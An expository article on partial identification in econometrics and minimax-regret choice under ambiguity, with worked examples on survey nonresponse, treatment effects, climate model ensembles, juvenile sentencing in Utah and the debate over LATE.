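# Partial identification and minimax-regret choice under permanently unresolved ambiguity

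## Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. A health service may hold complete records of every patient who took a drug and still not know how those patients would have fared without it. Anyone who has to act on such a quantity must choose without knowing its value, and minimax regret is one rule for doing so. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

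Partial identification comes from econometrics, which studies what can be inferred from data combined with assumptions. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied since the late 1980s what can be concluded from incomplete data, and he recommends minimax regret for acting on those conclusions. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, addresses a similar problem. Its agents remain permanently uncertain about some parts of their environment and guard against the worst case in those parts. Both approaches deal with ambiguity, which is uncertainty over a set of possibilities to which the decision maker assigns no single probability distribution. Macroeconomists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and climate scientists call it deep uncertainty.

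### Sampling and identification

A larger sample shrinks the margin of error, but some uncertainty does not shrink with more data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In a 1949 thought experiment, Koopmans imagined a researcher who already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Questions that this knowledge would answer are matters of sampling, while those it would leave open are matters of identification and mark "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect".

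Suppose a town wants to know what share of its households would use an evening bus. It asks 100 households at random, and all of them answer truthfully. The share in the sample will typically differ from the true share by about five percentage points. With 10,000 households the typical error falls to half a point, and a large enough sample can make it as small as the town wants.

Now suppose that one household in five never answers, however many the town asks, and that 60% of those who answer say yes. Even if the town asks every household, it learns only that 48% say yes, 32% say no and 20% don't answer. The true share who would take the bus could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the silent households would, to 68%, if all of them would. A larger sample adds answers and non-answers in the same proportion, so the 20-point gap remains. The usual margin of error leaves out this gap because it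 measures only how well the sample represents the households that answer. With 8,000 replies, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about one point.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) gives two general ways to resolve the ambiguity, which are to make stronger assumptions or to collect a different kind of data. The town could assume that silent households resemble the others, which gives an answer of 60%, or it could send someone to knock on doors. But an assumption is only as good as the reasons for believing it, and sometimes the missing data cannot be collected. Whether ambiguity is permanent therefore depends on the data the decision maker can get and the assumptions the decision maker is prepared to defend.

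### Two sources of permanent ambiguity

The bus survey illustrates the first source, a fixed quantity that nobody observes, in this case the true share of willing households. Missing survey answers are the mildest case. A harder one is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to a person under a treatment they did not receive. More careful data collection cannot recover it, so without further assumptions, data on treatments give bounds on their effects rather than single figures. A third case is a population that nobody sampled, such as the elderly patients whom a drug trial left out.

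With the second source of uncertainty, the agent sees every outcome, but the outcomes follow no stable law that the agent can represent, so past outcomes do not restrict future ones. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, introduce the idea with coins. Someone who tosses one coin many times can learn how often it lands heads, but if they toss a new coin each time and know next to nothing about any of them, they have no compelling reason to expect the next coin to behave like the average of the earlier ones.

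Their more exact version uses urns with five balls, each black or white. An unseen toss of a fair coin sets the colour of one ball, the "coin ball", at the start. The agent knows only that the other four include at least one black ball and at least one white. In the first set-up the urn never changes, and the agent repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The initial ambiguity fades because, in the long run, the share of black draws reveals the share of black balls.

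In the second set-up the coin ball keeps its colour in every urn, while a new administrator replaces the other four balls before each draw. No administrator knows what the earlier ones did, and each must obey only the rule about one ball of each colour. Even if somebody tells the agent that the coin ball is black, the next urn could hold two, three or four black balls, so the chance of drawing black lies somewhere between 40% and 80%. Ten million draws would not narrow this range. Epstein and Schneider describe the end point of learning in such an environment as "time-invariant ambiguity", meaning that the agent has learned whatever stays constant and can learn nothing more.

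A Bayesian puts probabilities on everything unknown and updates them as data arrive, and could object that the agent should do the same with the administrators. The standard Bayesian model for such a case treats the draws as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent who believes this is certain in advance that the share of black draws will settle down to some limit. Epstein and Schneider regard that as too ambitious, because nothing in the description of the changing urns guarantees a limit. A Bayesian can still maintain the objection by adopting probabilities that don't assume exchangeability, but the objection concerns how the agent should respond to the ambiguity, and the draws do not settle it.

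The two sources can produce the same numbers. Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, consider a row of urns with red and blue balls in which a share λ of the balls is common to all urns and the remainder varies from urn to urn in a way nobody understands. If a fraction θ of the common balls is red, the chance of red in any one urn lies between λθ and λθ + (1 − λ). With λ = 0.8 and θ = 0.6, the interval is 0.48 to 0.68, the same as in the bus survey, because in both cases the data can reveal an 80% part and provide no information about the other 20%. But the survey interval contains one true value, which will not change unless the households do, while the chance of red may differ from one urn to the next. A door-to-door count would therefore end the town's ambiguity for good, but the agent would learn nothing about the 20% in tomorrow's urn by opening yesterday's.

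Real problems often mix the two. Epstein and Seo describe a government that must choose between building a small and a large airport without knowing which airlines will fly there. Past markets provide some information about the airlines' costs and profits. In many markets, however, more than one pattern of entry is an equilibrium, meaning that no airline would gain by changing its own decision, and the government has no theory of which pattern the airlines settle on. Without such a theory, the past data are hard to interpret, so the airlines' costs and profits may stay only partially identified. The government also can't predict which equilibrium will occur in the next market.

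### States, options and welfare

Decision theory describes all these problems with three ingredients. An option, c, is something the decision maker can choose. A state, s, describes everything that affects the value of the available options. Welfare, w(c, s), is the value of option c in state s, or its expected value if the state leaves something to chance, such as a draw from an urn of known contents. The set S contains every state consistent with the data and the assumptions. For the town, a state is a share of willing households, and S runs from 48% to 68%. For the changing urns, a state has to specify the contents of urns that nobody has filled yet, which is why past draws rule out so few states.

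The list includes only possibilities that somebody has thought of, and Manski states that the theory applies only to these "known unknowns."

Ambiguity does not affect the choice if one option is best in every state. But when option A is better in one state and option B in another, nobody can follow the instruction to "choose the best option". Five substitute criteria recur in the literature.

- Dominance: discard c if some option d has w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every s in S and w(d, s) > w(c, s) for at least one. An option goes if another is never worse and sometimes better.
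- Subjective expected value: maximise Σ π(s) · w(c, s), summed over the states. The decision maker assigns a personal probability π(s) to each state and picks the option with the highest average.
- Maximin: maximise [min over s of w(c, s)]. The choice falls on the option whose worst possible expected value is highest.
- The Hurwicz rule: maximise α · [max over s of w(c, s)] + (1 − α) · [min over s of w(c, s)]. Each option's score is a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with a fixed weight α between 0 and 1 on the best.
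- Minimax regret: minimise, over c, the largest value across s of [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s). That difference is the regret of c against the true state, the value lost if s holds and the decision maker has not chosen the best option for s.

Dominance only removes options and usually leaves several. The other four rules select from those that remain, and each can select a different one. Suppose the town must pick one of five evening services, with the invented welfare figures below. Welfare varies linearly between the low and high ends of the range, so each service's worst case, best case and largest regret each occur at one of those ends. For the expected value, the town assigns probability 0.7 to the low end and 0.3 to the high end. For the Hurwicz rule, α is 0.7.

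| Option | Welfare at 48% | Welfare at 68% | Expected value | Worst case | Hurwicz score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bus | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Medium bus | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Large bus | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Taxi vouchers | 7 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Hired coach | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 |

The medium bus dominates the hired coach. Of the rest, expected value favours the taxi vouchers, maximin the small bus, the Hurwicz rule the large bus and minimax regret the medium bus. The best figures in the two welfare columns are 7 and 10, and the medium bus falls short of them by 4 and 2. Its largest regret is therefore 4, while every other option's is at least 5.

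Expected value and the Hurwicz rule both take weighted averages, but expected value weights each state by its probability, while the Hurwicz rule assigns its weight to each option's own best case. The vouchers do best when demand is low, and the large bus does best when demand is high.

Maximising expected value goes back to the 1700s. Maximin entered statistics with Abraham Wald's decision theory of 1950. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, notes that Wald called the rule "reasonable" and never said that it was optimal. Minimax regret dates from Leonard Savage's response to Wald in 1951. Savage worried that a decision maker who applied the worst-case rule directly to income might ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) recounts in *Minimax and the value of information*, and he suggested applying the rule to regret instead.

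Leonid Hurwicz set out his rule in a three-page discussion paper in February 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was mainly interested in the wider class of rules that depend only on best and worst cases, and later that year he showed that a few assumptions are enough to imply such a rule. Preferences must be transitive and respect a weak form of dominance. They must also stay the same when an option's values are swapped between states, or when states across which each option has the same value are merged. Two options with the same best case and the same worst case must then rank equally, whatever their other outcomes. Expected value and minimax regret avoid this result because under both, the states in which an option does well can matter.

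If the town could find out the true share, the choice of rule would not matter. At 48% all four rules select the vouchers, and at 68% all four select the large bus. Manski notes that, more generally, expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reduce to choosing the best option once the data reveal the state. A decision maker can therefore hope to end the disagreement by collecting more data when the uncertainty comes only from sampling. Under permanent ambiguity, the disagreement in the table remains, and eliminating dominated options cannot narrow the choice further. The question of how to choose among the remaining options "has no unambiguously correct answer", in Manski's words, but people still have to choose, and the option they end up with depends on the rule they follow.

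## Partial identification: what data and assumptions leave open

Every decision rule starts from S, the set of possible states. For a proportion or an average, S often reduces to an interval, and simple arithmetic gives its endpoints. The intervals below assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

### When some outcomes are missing

Suppose a researcher wants to know how common some outcome is in a population but observes it for only some of the members. The law of total probability splits the unknown figure into two parts:

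P(yes) = P(yes | observed) · P(observed) + P(yes | missing) · P(missing)

The vertical bar means "among". Enough data will reveal the share of outcomes that are missing and the share of "yes" among the rest. No amount of data reveals P(yes | missing), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives the two ends of the interval:

P(yes | observed) · P(observed) ≤ P(yes) ≤ P(yes | observed) · P(observed) + P(missing)

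The width of the interval is P(missing), the share of outcomes that are missing. In the bus survey, 0.2 of the answers are missing, and the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.68. The bound is sharp, meaning that every value inside it fits the data. For example, the true share would be 0.58 if half of the households that did not answer would take the bus.

Averages work the same way if the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. Incomes have no maximum, so a few missing ones could be enormous, and the data put no upper limit on the average. The median can still be bounded. If 20% of incomes are missing, the population median must lie between the 37.5th percentile of the observed incomes, where it falls if all the missing incomes are very low, and the 62.5th, where it falls if they are all very high.

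The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954. According to Manski, who began his own formal analysis in 1989, Cochran later played the suggestion down because the range of possible error it gave was too wide to be useful. But a wide interval is still informative, because researchers can see from it how much of any sharper answer would have to come from assumptions.

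### Comparing two treatments

In 1990 Manski applied the same reasoning to treatments. Someone who receives treatment a has a missing outcome under treatment b, and the other way round, so a comparison of treatments always involves missing data. Let y(t) be a person's outcome under treatment t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E stand for the mean. For each treatment,

E[y(t)] = E[y(t) | received t] · P(received t) + E[y(t) | did not receive t] · P(did not receive t)

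The data identify every term on the right-hand side except the mean outcome that people who did not receive t would have had under it. That mean must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a is the status quo, b is an innovation, and the outcome measures welfare. A health service has records of a large population in which 60% received a, with a mean outcome of 0.5, and 40% received b, with a mean outcome of 0.7.

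| | Status quo (a) | Innovation (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean outcome among them | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lowest possible mean if everyone received it | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Highest possible mean if everyone received it | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88 |

The welfare contrast is the mean under b minus the mean under a. Its lower bound L is the lowest possible mean under b minus the highest possible mean under a, or 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42. Its upper bound H is the highest possible mean under b minus the lowest possible mean under a, or 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. The contrast equals L only if all the patients who received b would have had perfect outcomes under a, and all those who received a would have had the worst possible outcomes under b. Such a population would be strange, but the records do not rule it out.

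Other figures would move the interval without shrinking it. Let p be the share who received a, A their mean outcome, and B the mean outcome of those who received b. Then:

L = −[p · A + (1 − p) · (1 − B)]

H = p · (1 − A) + (1 − p) · B

Both brackets in L contain only quantities between 0 and 1, so L is never above zero, and for the same reason H is never below it. H minus L is p + (1 − p), so the interval always has width 1 and includes zero, whatever the records contain. With no data, the interval would run from −1 to 1. The records halve that width because each person has two possible outcomes and the records contain only one of them. Manski concluded in 1999 that such evidence alone cannot show which treatment has the higher mean outcome. Even if every recipient of b had a perfect outcome and every recipient of a had the worst possible one, L would equal zero, so b could not be worse,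 but the two might still be equally good.

Even this interval assumes that the outcome scale has a known minimum and maximum, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that future patients will respond as the recorded ones would have. The second assumption fails for vaccines against an infectious disease.

A planner can still act when the interval includes zero. Under minimax regret, the planner would give b to some patients and a to the others. But the planner can't claim that the records show this choice to be the best one.

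### How assumptions narrow the interval

The most common way to get a single number is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. For treatments, this implies that people who did not receive b would have done as well on it, on average, as those who did. The two means are then 0.5 and 0.7, and the contrast is 0.2.

An ideal randomised trial justifies this assumption because a coin toss assigns treatment regardless of how well a patient would do on b. The same figures can therefore support an exact answer if they come from such a trial, but only an interval of width 1 if they come from medical records. In the records, doctors may have reserved b for the patients most likely to benefit, or patients may have chosen their own treatment. Manski pointed out that nobody can test the assumption against the data, since it concerns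 unobserved outcomes. Real trials often fall short of the ideal because some participants refuse the assigned treatment or drop out.

A weaker assumption is that some observed characteristic, called an instrumental variable, is unrelated to how well people would do, on average, under each treatment, though it may affect which treatment they receive. One example might be which clinician a patient happens to see. Each clinician's records then give a separate interval for the average outcome under a given treatment, and the true value must lie in all of these intervals.

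Manski illustrates this with three clinicians whose records put the probability of survival in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the patients of all three have the same survival probability, it must lie in the overlap, [0.5, 0.6]. The first clinician's interval is the narrowest but adds nothing, because the other two already determine both ends of the overlap. The data can also refute the assumption. If the second interval had ended at 0.45, it would not have overlapped with the third, so the three groups of patients could not all have had the same survival probability.

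An instrumental variable can show which treatment is better without identifying the exact effect. Suppose the 60/40 records come from two clinics of equal size. The first gives everyone a, with a mean outcome of 0.5. The second gives a to 20% of its patients, whose mean outcome is also 0.5, and b to the other 80%, whose mean outcome is 0.7. Pooling the clinics reproduces the original figures. Assume also that the two clinics' patients would respond alike, on average, to each treatment. Then the first clinic shows that the mean under a is exactly 0.5, and the second shows that the mean under b is between 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76. The contrast is therefore between 0.06 and 0.26, so b is better.

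Other assumptions restrict how people respond to treatment. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers drug trials that test only a few doses. If a higher dose never makes the disease more likely or side effects less likely, a trial of two doses also bounds what would happen at the doses between them. Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients have the disease on no drug and 20% have it on a double dose. On a single dose, which the trial did not test, the figure must lie between 20% and 60%.

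Applied to the 60/40 records, four sets of assumptions give the following results.

| Assumption added to the records | Welfare contrast |
|---|---|
| None | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| Nobody does worse on b than on a | 0 to 0.58 |
| The two clinics' patients respond alike | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Treatments were as good as random | 0.2 |

The interval in the second row excludes negative values only because the assumption rules them out. The interval in the third row is narrower because it uses information about where each patient was treated. This relies on the clinics' patients being alike, so anyone who doubts that has to use a wider interval.

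Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. The more a researcher assumes, the less credible the conclusions become. If one assumption implies another, conclusions drawn from the stronger one can be no more credible than those drawn from the weaker one. But the law doesn't measure how credible either set of conclusions is, and it can't rank two assumptions when neither implies the other. Manski treats credibility as subjective and doubts that anyone can define it in depth, noting that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". He advises starting with the weakest assumptions, which people who disagree about much else can share, and then showing what each stronger one adds.

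With more than two policies, the same process may rank some of them and leave others unranked. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, finds that such partial rankings depend on the assumptions, on which policies are feasible and on how the planner values gains to different people. A change in what the planner values can therefore settle a comparison that the data left open.

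### The dispute over single numbers

Most applied researchers still report single numbers. Manski criticizes much of policy analysis for "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. He calls one form of this "dueling certitudes". In the 60/40 case, for example, one team might assume random treatment and report that b raises welfare by 0.2, while another might assume that doctors gave b to the healthiest patients and report that it lowers welfare by 0.1. Both figures fit the records, but readers would not learn this from either report. Manski blames incentives, since strong new findings advance scientists' careers and the public wants simple answers. He also objects to using Occam's razor or convention to pick one hypothesis from the many that fit.

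In his 2025 paper, Manski directs the criticism at two schools of econometrics. Structural modellers build a model of how people behave and estimate its parameters. He thinks they are right to ask what a policy would do, but that they rely on assumptions too strong to believe. Design-based researchers look for experiments, or for policies that happen to resemble them, and estimate effects only where the comparison is convincing. He thinks their answers are credible but don't address the right question.

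His main example is the local average treatment effect, or LATE, which Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced in 1994. It is the average effect among "compliers", the people whose treatment would change if the instrumental variable changed. In the two-clinic example, the compliers are the 80% who would receive b at the second clinic and a at the first. The overall mean is 0.66 at the second clinic and 0.50 at the first. The compliers' change in treatment accounts for the whole difference of 0.16, so the average effect on them is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. The other 20% would receive a at either clinic, so nobody has observed their outcomes under b.

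A planner who must choose one treatment for everyone needs to know the average effect on the whole population. Manski argues that researchers who cannot estimate this effect credibly should report bounds on it. Instead, he writes, they have turned to an effect they can estimate, the local average treatment effect (LATE), and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". In 1996 he considered LATE only "an algebraic curiosity", and he says he did not foresee how widely economists would adopt it. The epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán (2014) describe the choice of LATE over the population average as contentious and note that several authors have questioned LATE's value for clinical practice and policy.

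Supporters see the same movement as progress, and Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke have called it a "credibility revolution". *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) is the fullest reply to the critics, and answers similar attacks by the economists Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Sergio Urzua. Imbens traces the movement to a failure of the older methods. In 1986 Robert LaLonde found that standard econometric models, including Heckman's, could not reliably use non-experimental data to recover the result of a randomised experiment on a job programme. Imbens therefore argues that a credible estimate for part of the population is worth more than an estimate for the whole population that few people should believe.

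Imbens does not claim that compliers are always the people of interest. Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected earnings, and his compliers were the men who served only because of their lottery number. They are the right group for deciding how to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, though they may be the wrong group for predicting the effects of a future draft that takes in more people. But men who were too ill to serve stayed out of the military whatever their lottery number, so the lottery provides no basis for estimating how service would affect them.

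Policymakers can also combine several imperfect studies. Imbens imagines California deciding whether to cut class sizes, with evidence from an experiment in Tennessee, a quirk of class-size rules in Israel and natural variation in Connecticut. None of the three studies settles the question for California, but a positive result in any of them would shift his beliefs towards a larger benefit there. This defence works for someone willing to hold and revise probabilistic beliefs about California. It is less useful to the planner Manski has in mind, who will not put probabilities on how the three places differ.

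Imbens and Manski disagree less about bounds than the tone of their debate suggests. Imbens calls Manski's approach "a coherent perspective, and a useful one", and he would report bounds and LATE together. He argues for including LATE with the example of a drug trial in which some patients assigned to the drug do not take it. The bounds on the drug's average effect on survival run from −1/4 to 1/4. He says the same bounds are consistent with a LATE, the average effect on compliers, of either −1/8 or +1/8, and that a decision maker should be less willing to give everyone the drug if it is −1/8.

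The probabilities in his footnote do not produce both cases, but the following ones do. Suppose half the patients are compliers. In the first case, 3/8 of untreated patients survive, whether or not they are compliers, and 1/4 of treated compliers survive. In the second case, these shares are 5/8 and 3/4. The bounds on the average effect are −1/4 to 1/4 in both cases.

Whether the difference between the cases should matter depends on what the decision maker can do. If the choice is whether to offer the drug, and the same half would accept it, only the effect on compliers matters. Without any further assumption, the offer would change survival in the whole group by −1/16 or +1/16. If the choice is whether to give the drug to everyone, the other half matters just as much, and the trial contains no evidence of how the drug would affect them. The bounds already incorporate the effect on compliers,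 so a planner who relies on the bounds alone has no reason to treat the two cases differently. Imbens's intuition that the planner should treat them differently requires some belief that the patients who refused the drug would respond like those who took it. That belief may well be reasonable, but it is an extra assumption, and reporting the bounds beside LATE shows how much depends on it.

### Climate models

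The same problem arises in climate science. Several dozen groups run climate models that share the basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they approximate them. Researchers compare projections from different models in collections called multi-model ensembles. They have not been able to identify a best model from the historical record, so Manski describes climate models as partially identified. Measurements from before modern instruments are patchy, and nobody can observe how the climate would have developed if past emissions had been different.

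Nearly all methods merge the ensemble into one projection, often by taking a simple or weighted average. Modellers do this partly because they think policymakers want a single figure, and partly because an average of several models matches the past climate better than the individual models do on average. Manski replies that the better match follows from algebra for common measures of error, such as squared error. Suppose two models predict 5 and 7 for a quantity whose true value is 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction is 6, and its squared error is 4, which is lower than 5 but higher than the first model's error of 1. The squared error of an average prediction can never exceed the average of the squared errors, however bad the models are, so the comparison is not evidence that averaging will predict the future well.

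Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose keeping the models separate. Their planner treats each credible model as possibly correct, gives the models no weights and compares policies by minimax regret. They apply the method using a simple model of the trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

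An ensemble is a less reliable guide to what is possible than the bounds on a treatment effect. The 60/40 interval includes every value that fits the records, whereas an ensemble includes only the models that people have built and chosen to submit, a practice that the climate scientist Reto Knutti has called "model democracy". Its range may be too narrow because the models share a mistake, or too wide because it includes models that would fail closer scrutiny. A planner who takes the ensemble as S assumes that at least one of its models is close enough to the truth, which is a much stronger assumption than that outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

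## The minimax-regret treatment rule when the range is known

A planner knows only that the welfare contrast between an innovation and the status quo lies in [L, H], where L < 0 < H, so either treatment could be better. The planner treats a large population whose members look alike, and can give the innovation to any randomly chosen share d of them while the rest stay on the status quo. The allocation is fractional when d lies strictly between 0 and 1.

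### Deriving the share

Let W₀ be mean welfare if everyone receives the status quo, and let Δ be the true contrast. When a share d receives the innovation, mean welfare is

W₀ + d · Δ

If Δ is positive, it is best to give everyone the innovation, which yields W₀ + Δ. Giving it only to a share d yields Δ(1 − d) less, because everyone else misses the benefit. This loss can be as large as H(1 − d). If Δ is negative, it is best to give the innovation to no one. Giving it to a share d then lowers welfare by |Δ|d, which can be as large as |L|d.

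As d rises, H(1 − d) falls and |L|d climbs. Wherever the two differ, the planner can reduce the larger one by changing d a little, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

H(1 − d) = |L| · d

d = H / (H + |L|) = H / (H − L)

At that share, the largest regret is H|L| / (H − L). The two lines cross only once, so no other share does as well. Manski (2005) proved a more general version in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*. When there are two treatments and each is better than the other in some state, the minimax-regret rule gives each treatment to some people, in a unique proportion. This holds regardless of why the evidence is incomplete, provided that the largest regrets change smoothly as the share changes.

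Suppose L = −0.2 and H = 0.6. The share is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

| Share given the innovation | Regret if the contrast is 0.6 | Regret if the contrast is −0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A planner who could not split the population would give everyone the innovation and risk a regret of up to 0.2. Splitting lowers that maximum to 0.15. But if the true contrast is 0.2, in the middle of the range, the planner loses 0.05 by leaving a quarter of the population on the status quo.

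The share of 0.75 is also the proportion of the interval that lies above zero. A Bayesian who considered every value in the interval equally likely would put the chance that the innovation is better at 75%, but would still give it to everyone. The expected contrast is 0.2, so treating the whole population maximizes expected welfare. The 75% split makes sense only for a planner who does not trust those probabilities enough to act on them.

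Regret depends only on the contrast, so the planner can use the formula without knowing W₀. In the 60/40 medical records example, the contrast lies between −0.42 and 0.58. That interval has width 1, so the share equals H, and 58% of patients would receive the innovation, with a largest regret of about 0.24. If the planner also assumes that nobody does worse on the innovation, L rises to zero and the share rises to 100%.

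### Maximin and a known status quo

Under maximin, the planner chooses the split whose lowest possible mean welfare is highest. If the planner knows W₀ from experience, that minimum is W₀ + dL. Because L is negative, the minimum falls as more people receive the innovation, so the planner gives the innovation to no one.

The maximin choice does not depend on H. If the contrast could be anywhere from −0.001 to 0.6, a maximin planner would still keep everyone on the status quo, giving up a possible gain of 0.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.001. The minimax-regret planner would give the innovation to 99.8% of the population.

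Manski considers maximin's reputation as "ultra-conservative" well deserved. A planner can err by adopting a worse innovation or by rejecting a better one. Maximin rules out the first error but puts no limit on the second, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason to treat them so differently. A planner may have a reason in a particular case, for example if patients would lose trust in a health service that harmed them. That loss of trust is part of welfare, though, and the planner can account for it by lowering L and H.

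A maximin planner chooses the treatment with the higher guaranteed outcome. This favors a known status quo, because its guaranteed outcome is its actual one. When both treatments are uncertain, the planner compares their lowest possible means. In the 60/40 records these are 0.30 for the status quo and 0.28 for the innovation, so the planner chooses the status quo. If the patients who received the innovation had averaged 0.8 instead of 0.7, its lowest possible mean would have been 0.32, and the planner would have given it to everyone.

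### Sentencing young offenders in Utah

In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*, Manski (2013) applies these rules to data he had analysed with Daniel Nagin. The population is boys under 16 convicted of an offence in Utah. Under the status quo, judges decide whether to send each boy to residential confinement. The innovation would make confinement mandatory. Welfare is the share of boys who commit no crime in the two years after sentencing.

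Under the judges' discretion, that share was 0.39. Without assumptions about how judges choose sentences or how boys respond to them, the data show only that the share under mandatory confinement would be between 0.03 and 0.92. The contrast is therefore between −0.36 and 0.53. Maximin would leave the judges' discretion in place. Under minimax regret, Utah would randomly assign 0.53 / 0.89, or 60%, of offenders to mandatory confinement. The largest regret from this split would be 0.21, against 0.36 for confining everyone and 0.53 for changing nothing.

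The interval is so wide because judges had confined few boys. Its width, 0.89, is the share of boys whose behaviour after confinement nobody observed, so judges must have confined about 11%. If Utah adopted the split, it would confine nearly two in three boys instead of about one in nine, and the only evidence for the increase is that confinement might work very well.

Many readers will find that conclusion hard to accept, partly because the measure of welfare counts later crimes but ignores what confinement does to the boys or costs the state. If these harms mattered as much as a fall of 0.25 in the crime-free share, the contrast would run from −0.61 to 0.28, and the rule would assign 31% to mandatory confinement instead of 60%. The rule itself also contributes, because a minimax-regret planner takes an innovation's best case as seriously as its worst, and the best case is usually very good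 when almost nothing is known about the innovation.

### One population or one decision

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, uses an imaginary disease called x-pox to explain the appeal of splitting a population between treatments. Everybody in a community catches it, and nobody survives without effective treatment. Exactly one of two treatments works, but researchers do not know which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, half the community will certainly survive. No patient can hedge this way, but the community can, much as an investor spreads money over several assets. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

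Minimax regret and maximin both lead to the even split, since neither treatment is safe. The two rules differ if it is also possible that neither treatment works. Every split then has a worst case of no survivors, so maximin gives the agency no basis for choosing among the splits. Minimax regret still leads to the even split, because no policy could save anyone in the added state, so every policy has zero regret there.

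Splitting a population between two treatments is different from tossing a coin to decide what everybody gets. If the range is −0.2 to 0.6 and a weighted coin lands on the innovation 75% of the time, the average regret over many tosses is at most 0.15, the same as when 75% of the population gets the innovation. But the planner tosses the coin only once, and if the innovation is better by 0.6 and the coin lands on the status quo, the whole population loses 0.6, whereas the loss under the 75/25 split cannot exceed 0.15.

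The planner also has little reason to follow the coin toss. If the coin lands on the status quo, choosing the status quo risks a regret of 0.6, while choosing the innovation risks only 0.2. A planner who applies minimax regret again after the toss will choose the innovation whichever way the coin lands. For a single irreversible decision, such as whether to build a dam, the toss helps only a planner who averages regret over its outcomes and can commit to the result.

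A clinician with one patient cannot divide that patient among several doses. In a recent analysis of drug doses, Manski therefore lets a health agency spread its patients over several doses but requires the clinician to choose one. A clinician who uses minimax regret sometimes chooses a dose that no trial has tested, because an intermediate dose can limit regret for a single patient as a split does for a population.

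The formula for d also assumes that welfare is linear in the mean outcome, so that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same at any level of that outcome. Suppose instead that the planner measures welfare by the logarithm of the mean outcome, so that losses matter more when outcomes are already poor. If the status quo yields 0.3 and the innovation yields between 0.1 and 0.9, the contrast in mean outcomes still runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Manski derives the logarithmic version of the rule, and with these numbers the share assigned to the innovation falls from 75% to 50%. At an even split, the mean outcome is either 0.2 or 0.6, which is two-thirds of the best attainable outcome in each case (0.3 and 0.9 respectively). The maximin choice does not change, because taking logarithms does not alter which outcome is worst.

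A Bayesian planner may also split the community between treatments if welfare is logarithmic. Consider a version of x-pox where the two treatments have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 of working. A Bayesian with linear welfare gives everyone the treatment more likely to work, but one with logarithmic welfare gives it to only 70% of the community, because losing everybody would be infinitely bad. A planner can therefore favour diversification without adopting minimax regret, though a planner who does adopt it splits even when welfare is linear.

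The calculation also fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Vaccinating 75% of a town may protect most of the other 25%, so mean welfare does not rise linearly with d. Manski gives carbon emissions as a more extreme case. Governments could impose different limits on different firms, but they could not confine the effects to those firms, because emissions anywhere affect the climate everywhere.

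### Treating equals unequally

When Manski presents fractional allocations in lectures, listeners often object that people who are alike should receive the same treatment. He replies that a random split satisfies this principle ex ante, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but violates it ex post, because some people receive one treatment and some the other.

Democracies usually insist on ex post equality, meaning that similar people get the same outcome and not just the same chances. Two Americans with the same income and deductions, for example, owe the same federal income tax. But governments also select people at random for tax audits, jury service and airport screening, and the United States used a lottery for the Vietnam draft. Medical ethics permits randomised trials when nobody knows which treatment is better, and the planner is in the same position.

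These precedents show that some random inequality is acceptable, but they do not quite cover this case. As Manski acknowledges, governments did not introduce the lotteries to cope with uncertainty, and people who enter medical trials normally volunteer. A boy whom Utah assigned at random to mandatory confinement would have no choice. He could fairly complain that another boy with the same record had gone before a judge, and that the state had no evidence either was better off.

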